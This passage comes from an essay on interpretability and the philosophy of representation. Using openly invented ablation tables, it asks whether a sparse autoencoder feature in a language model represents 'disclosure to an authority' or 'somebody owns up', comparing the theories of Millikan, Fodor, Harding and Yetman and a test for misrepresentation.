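Real results are likely to be less tidy. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, features with clear descriptions of what activates them may have weak or unexpected effects. Suppose the results for the eight kinds of scene and the new scenes are the same as before, but ablation gives the following invented results.

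| Context | Average activity | Change in expected consequences after ablation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penitent and priest | 1.1 | −0.9 |
| Pupil and teacher | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Engineer and regulator | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| Patient and doctor | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Traveller and customs officer | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Before drawing conclusions about content, the analyst should check whether the zeros reflect a real absence of effect. Other features may take over when this one is missing, or this feature may affect attention much later in the text, beyond where effects were measured. In some texts, the information may also be irrelevant to the next token. If a customs form continues with "Date:", for example, the model can predict that token without information about disclosure. Harding therefore advises looking for effects only where the property should matter to the output. The analyst could hold likely substitutes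 at their normal values, measure effects over the next few hundred tokens, and use texts in which the officer is about to respond.

If the zeros survive these checks, the theories differ on what the feature represents. On causal theories, that depends only on what activates the feature, which hasn't changed. On Dretske's version, the feature may still represent a disjunction because of occasional stray activations, but none of these theories gives a reason to treat the customs form differently from the confession. On Fodor's, for instance, the feature still means disclosure to an authority if its stray responses depend on its response to disclosures, even though the later layers don't use it in three of the five contexts.

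On a consumer-based theory such as Millikan's, the feature's content depends on the cases in which the later layers used it successfully. In those cases, somebody had done wrong and owned up to it, so the feature means that somebody owns up. Its activity on the customs form is false, since the traveller has nothing to own up to. This activity would be a by-product that training did not remove, because activity with no effect on the output has no effect on the loss.

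Freiesleben's definition gives the same answer as Millikan's theory, but for a different reason. The feature is active when somebody owns up, and removing it changes the model's predictions about what follows, so it represents owning up. The extra activity on customs forms doesn't matter under this definition. "Disclosure to an authority" meets the first condition but, in most contexts, not the second.

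Harding's criteria allow a third answer, because whether a feature meets them depends on the task. The feature could represent disclosure when the model is predicting stories about confession, but not when it is predicting paperwork. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that this relativity makes representations explain too little. Someone with a map of Toronto should be able to use it to get between any two points in the city, not just from the railway station to one shopping centre. Yetman asks whether a state carries information about something, whether the system can exploit that information, whether doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and whether the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. The feature in the table has no effect in three of the five contexts, so it fails to support robust behaviour related to disclosure, though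 it supports behaviour related to owning up more robustly.

If the checks hold, "somebody owns up" is the better account of what the feature represents, because it explains why the feature affects the output where it does and why training kept it. "Disclosure to an authority" is still the better description of what activates it. A company that sets an alarm on the feature needs this second description, but a company that plans to remove the feature needs to know that doing so won't affect its customs paperwork.

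### What a misfire would look like

In the first set of results, the feature was active on 11% of the scenes in which the engineer asks the regulator for the weather report. These activations are errors if the feature means "disclosure to an authority", but they would all be correct if it means "disclosure to an authority, or a request to an authority for a report".

Harding's test for misrepresentation offers a way to decide. If the feature is wrong on these scenes, the later layers are treating a question as a disclosure, so the model should overestimate the probability that the regulator opens an investigation. Setting the feature to zero should correct this and improve the model's predictions of how such texts continue. If requests for reports are part of what the feature means, setting it to zero should make the predictions worse, as it does for real disclosures.

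The analyst can apply this test to several hypotheses about what the feature represents. For each hypothesis, the analyst finds the activations that would be errors if it were true, sets the feature to zero there, and measures the average change in loss over the next ten tokens. The figures are again invented.

| Proposed content | Activations that would be errors | Change in loss after setting them to zero |
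| --- | --- | --- |
| Somebody owns up | Customs forms, medical histories, fault reports | +0.12 |
| Disclosure to an authority | Requests for the weather report | −0.08 |
| Disclosure to an authority, or a request to one for a report | None | Nothing to correct |

"Somebody owns up" does badly because the feature's activity on customs forms, which would be an error under that description, was helping the model, and removing it makes the predictions worse. Removing the supposed errors under "disclosure to an authority" improves the predictions, so that description does well. The disjunction has no errors to remove, so it doesn't explain why the model improves when the feature is turned off on weather reports.

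Being able to identify errors is evidence that a feature has determinate content, because an activation can be an error only if the content excludes that case. If the content were a disjunction of everything that activates the feature, no activation could be an error. When the model's predictions get worse on the stray cases and recover after a correction, the analyst has a standard for calling those activations errors that doesn't come from the label. The same test works when a feature is wrongly inactive. If the feature doesn't activate on "signed customs declaration", raising it to its usual value for customs forms should lower the loss.

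Not everyone thinks a theory of representation should mention error. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) considers Harding's third criterion redundant for its own purposes, and Yetman rejects it because a correct representation can lead to failure and an incorrect one to success. A traveller with an accurate map who holds the compass backwards will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map shows only the highways correctly will do well by staying on them. So a bad prediction isn't enough to establish misrepresentation, since the later layers might represent the question correctly and then draw a poor conclusion from it. That is a reason to test the correction on many scenes and to check that it removes the mistaken expectation of an investigation in particular. Errors are still relevant to deciding which of several contents a feature has, because Yetman's argument concerns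 whether a state represents anything at all.

The evidence from errors is also limited, because it counts against a disjunction that includes weather reports but not against a complete list of the kinds of disclosure. And an activation that looks like a misfire may not be one. The layer 29 feature labeled "references to coffee" seems to misfire on "coffin". But when Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model wrote "casket" instead, so the feature had apparently been helping the model to produce "coffin", and the mistake was in the label.
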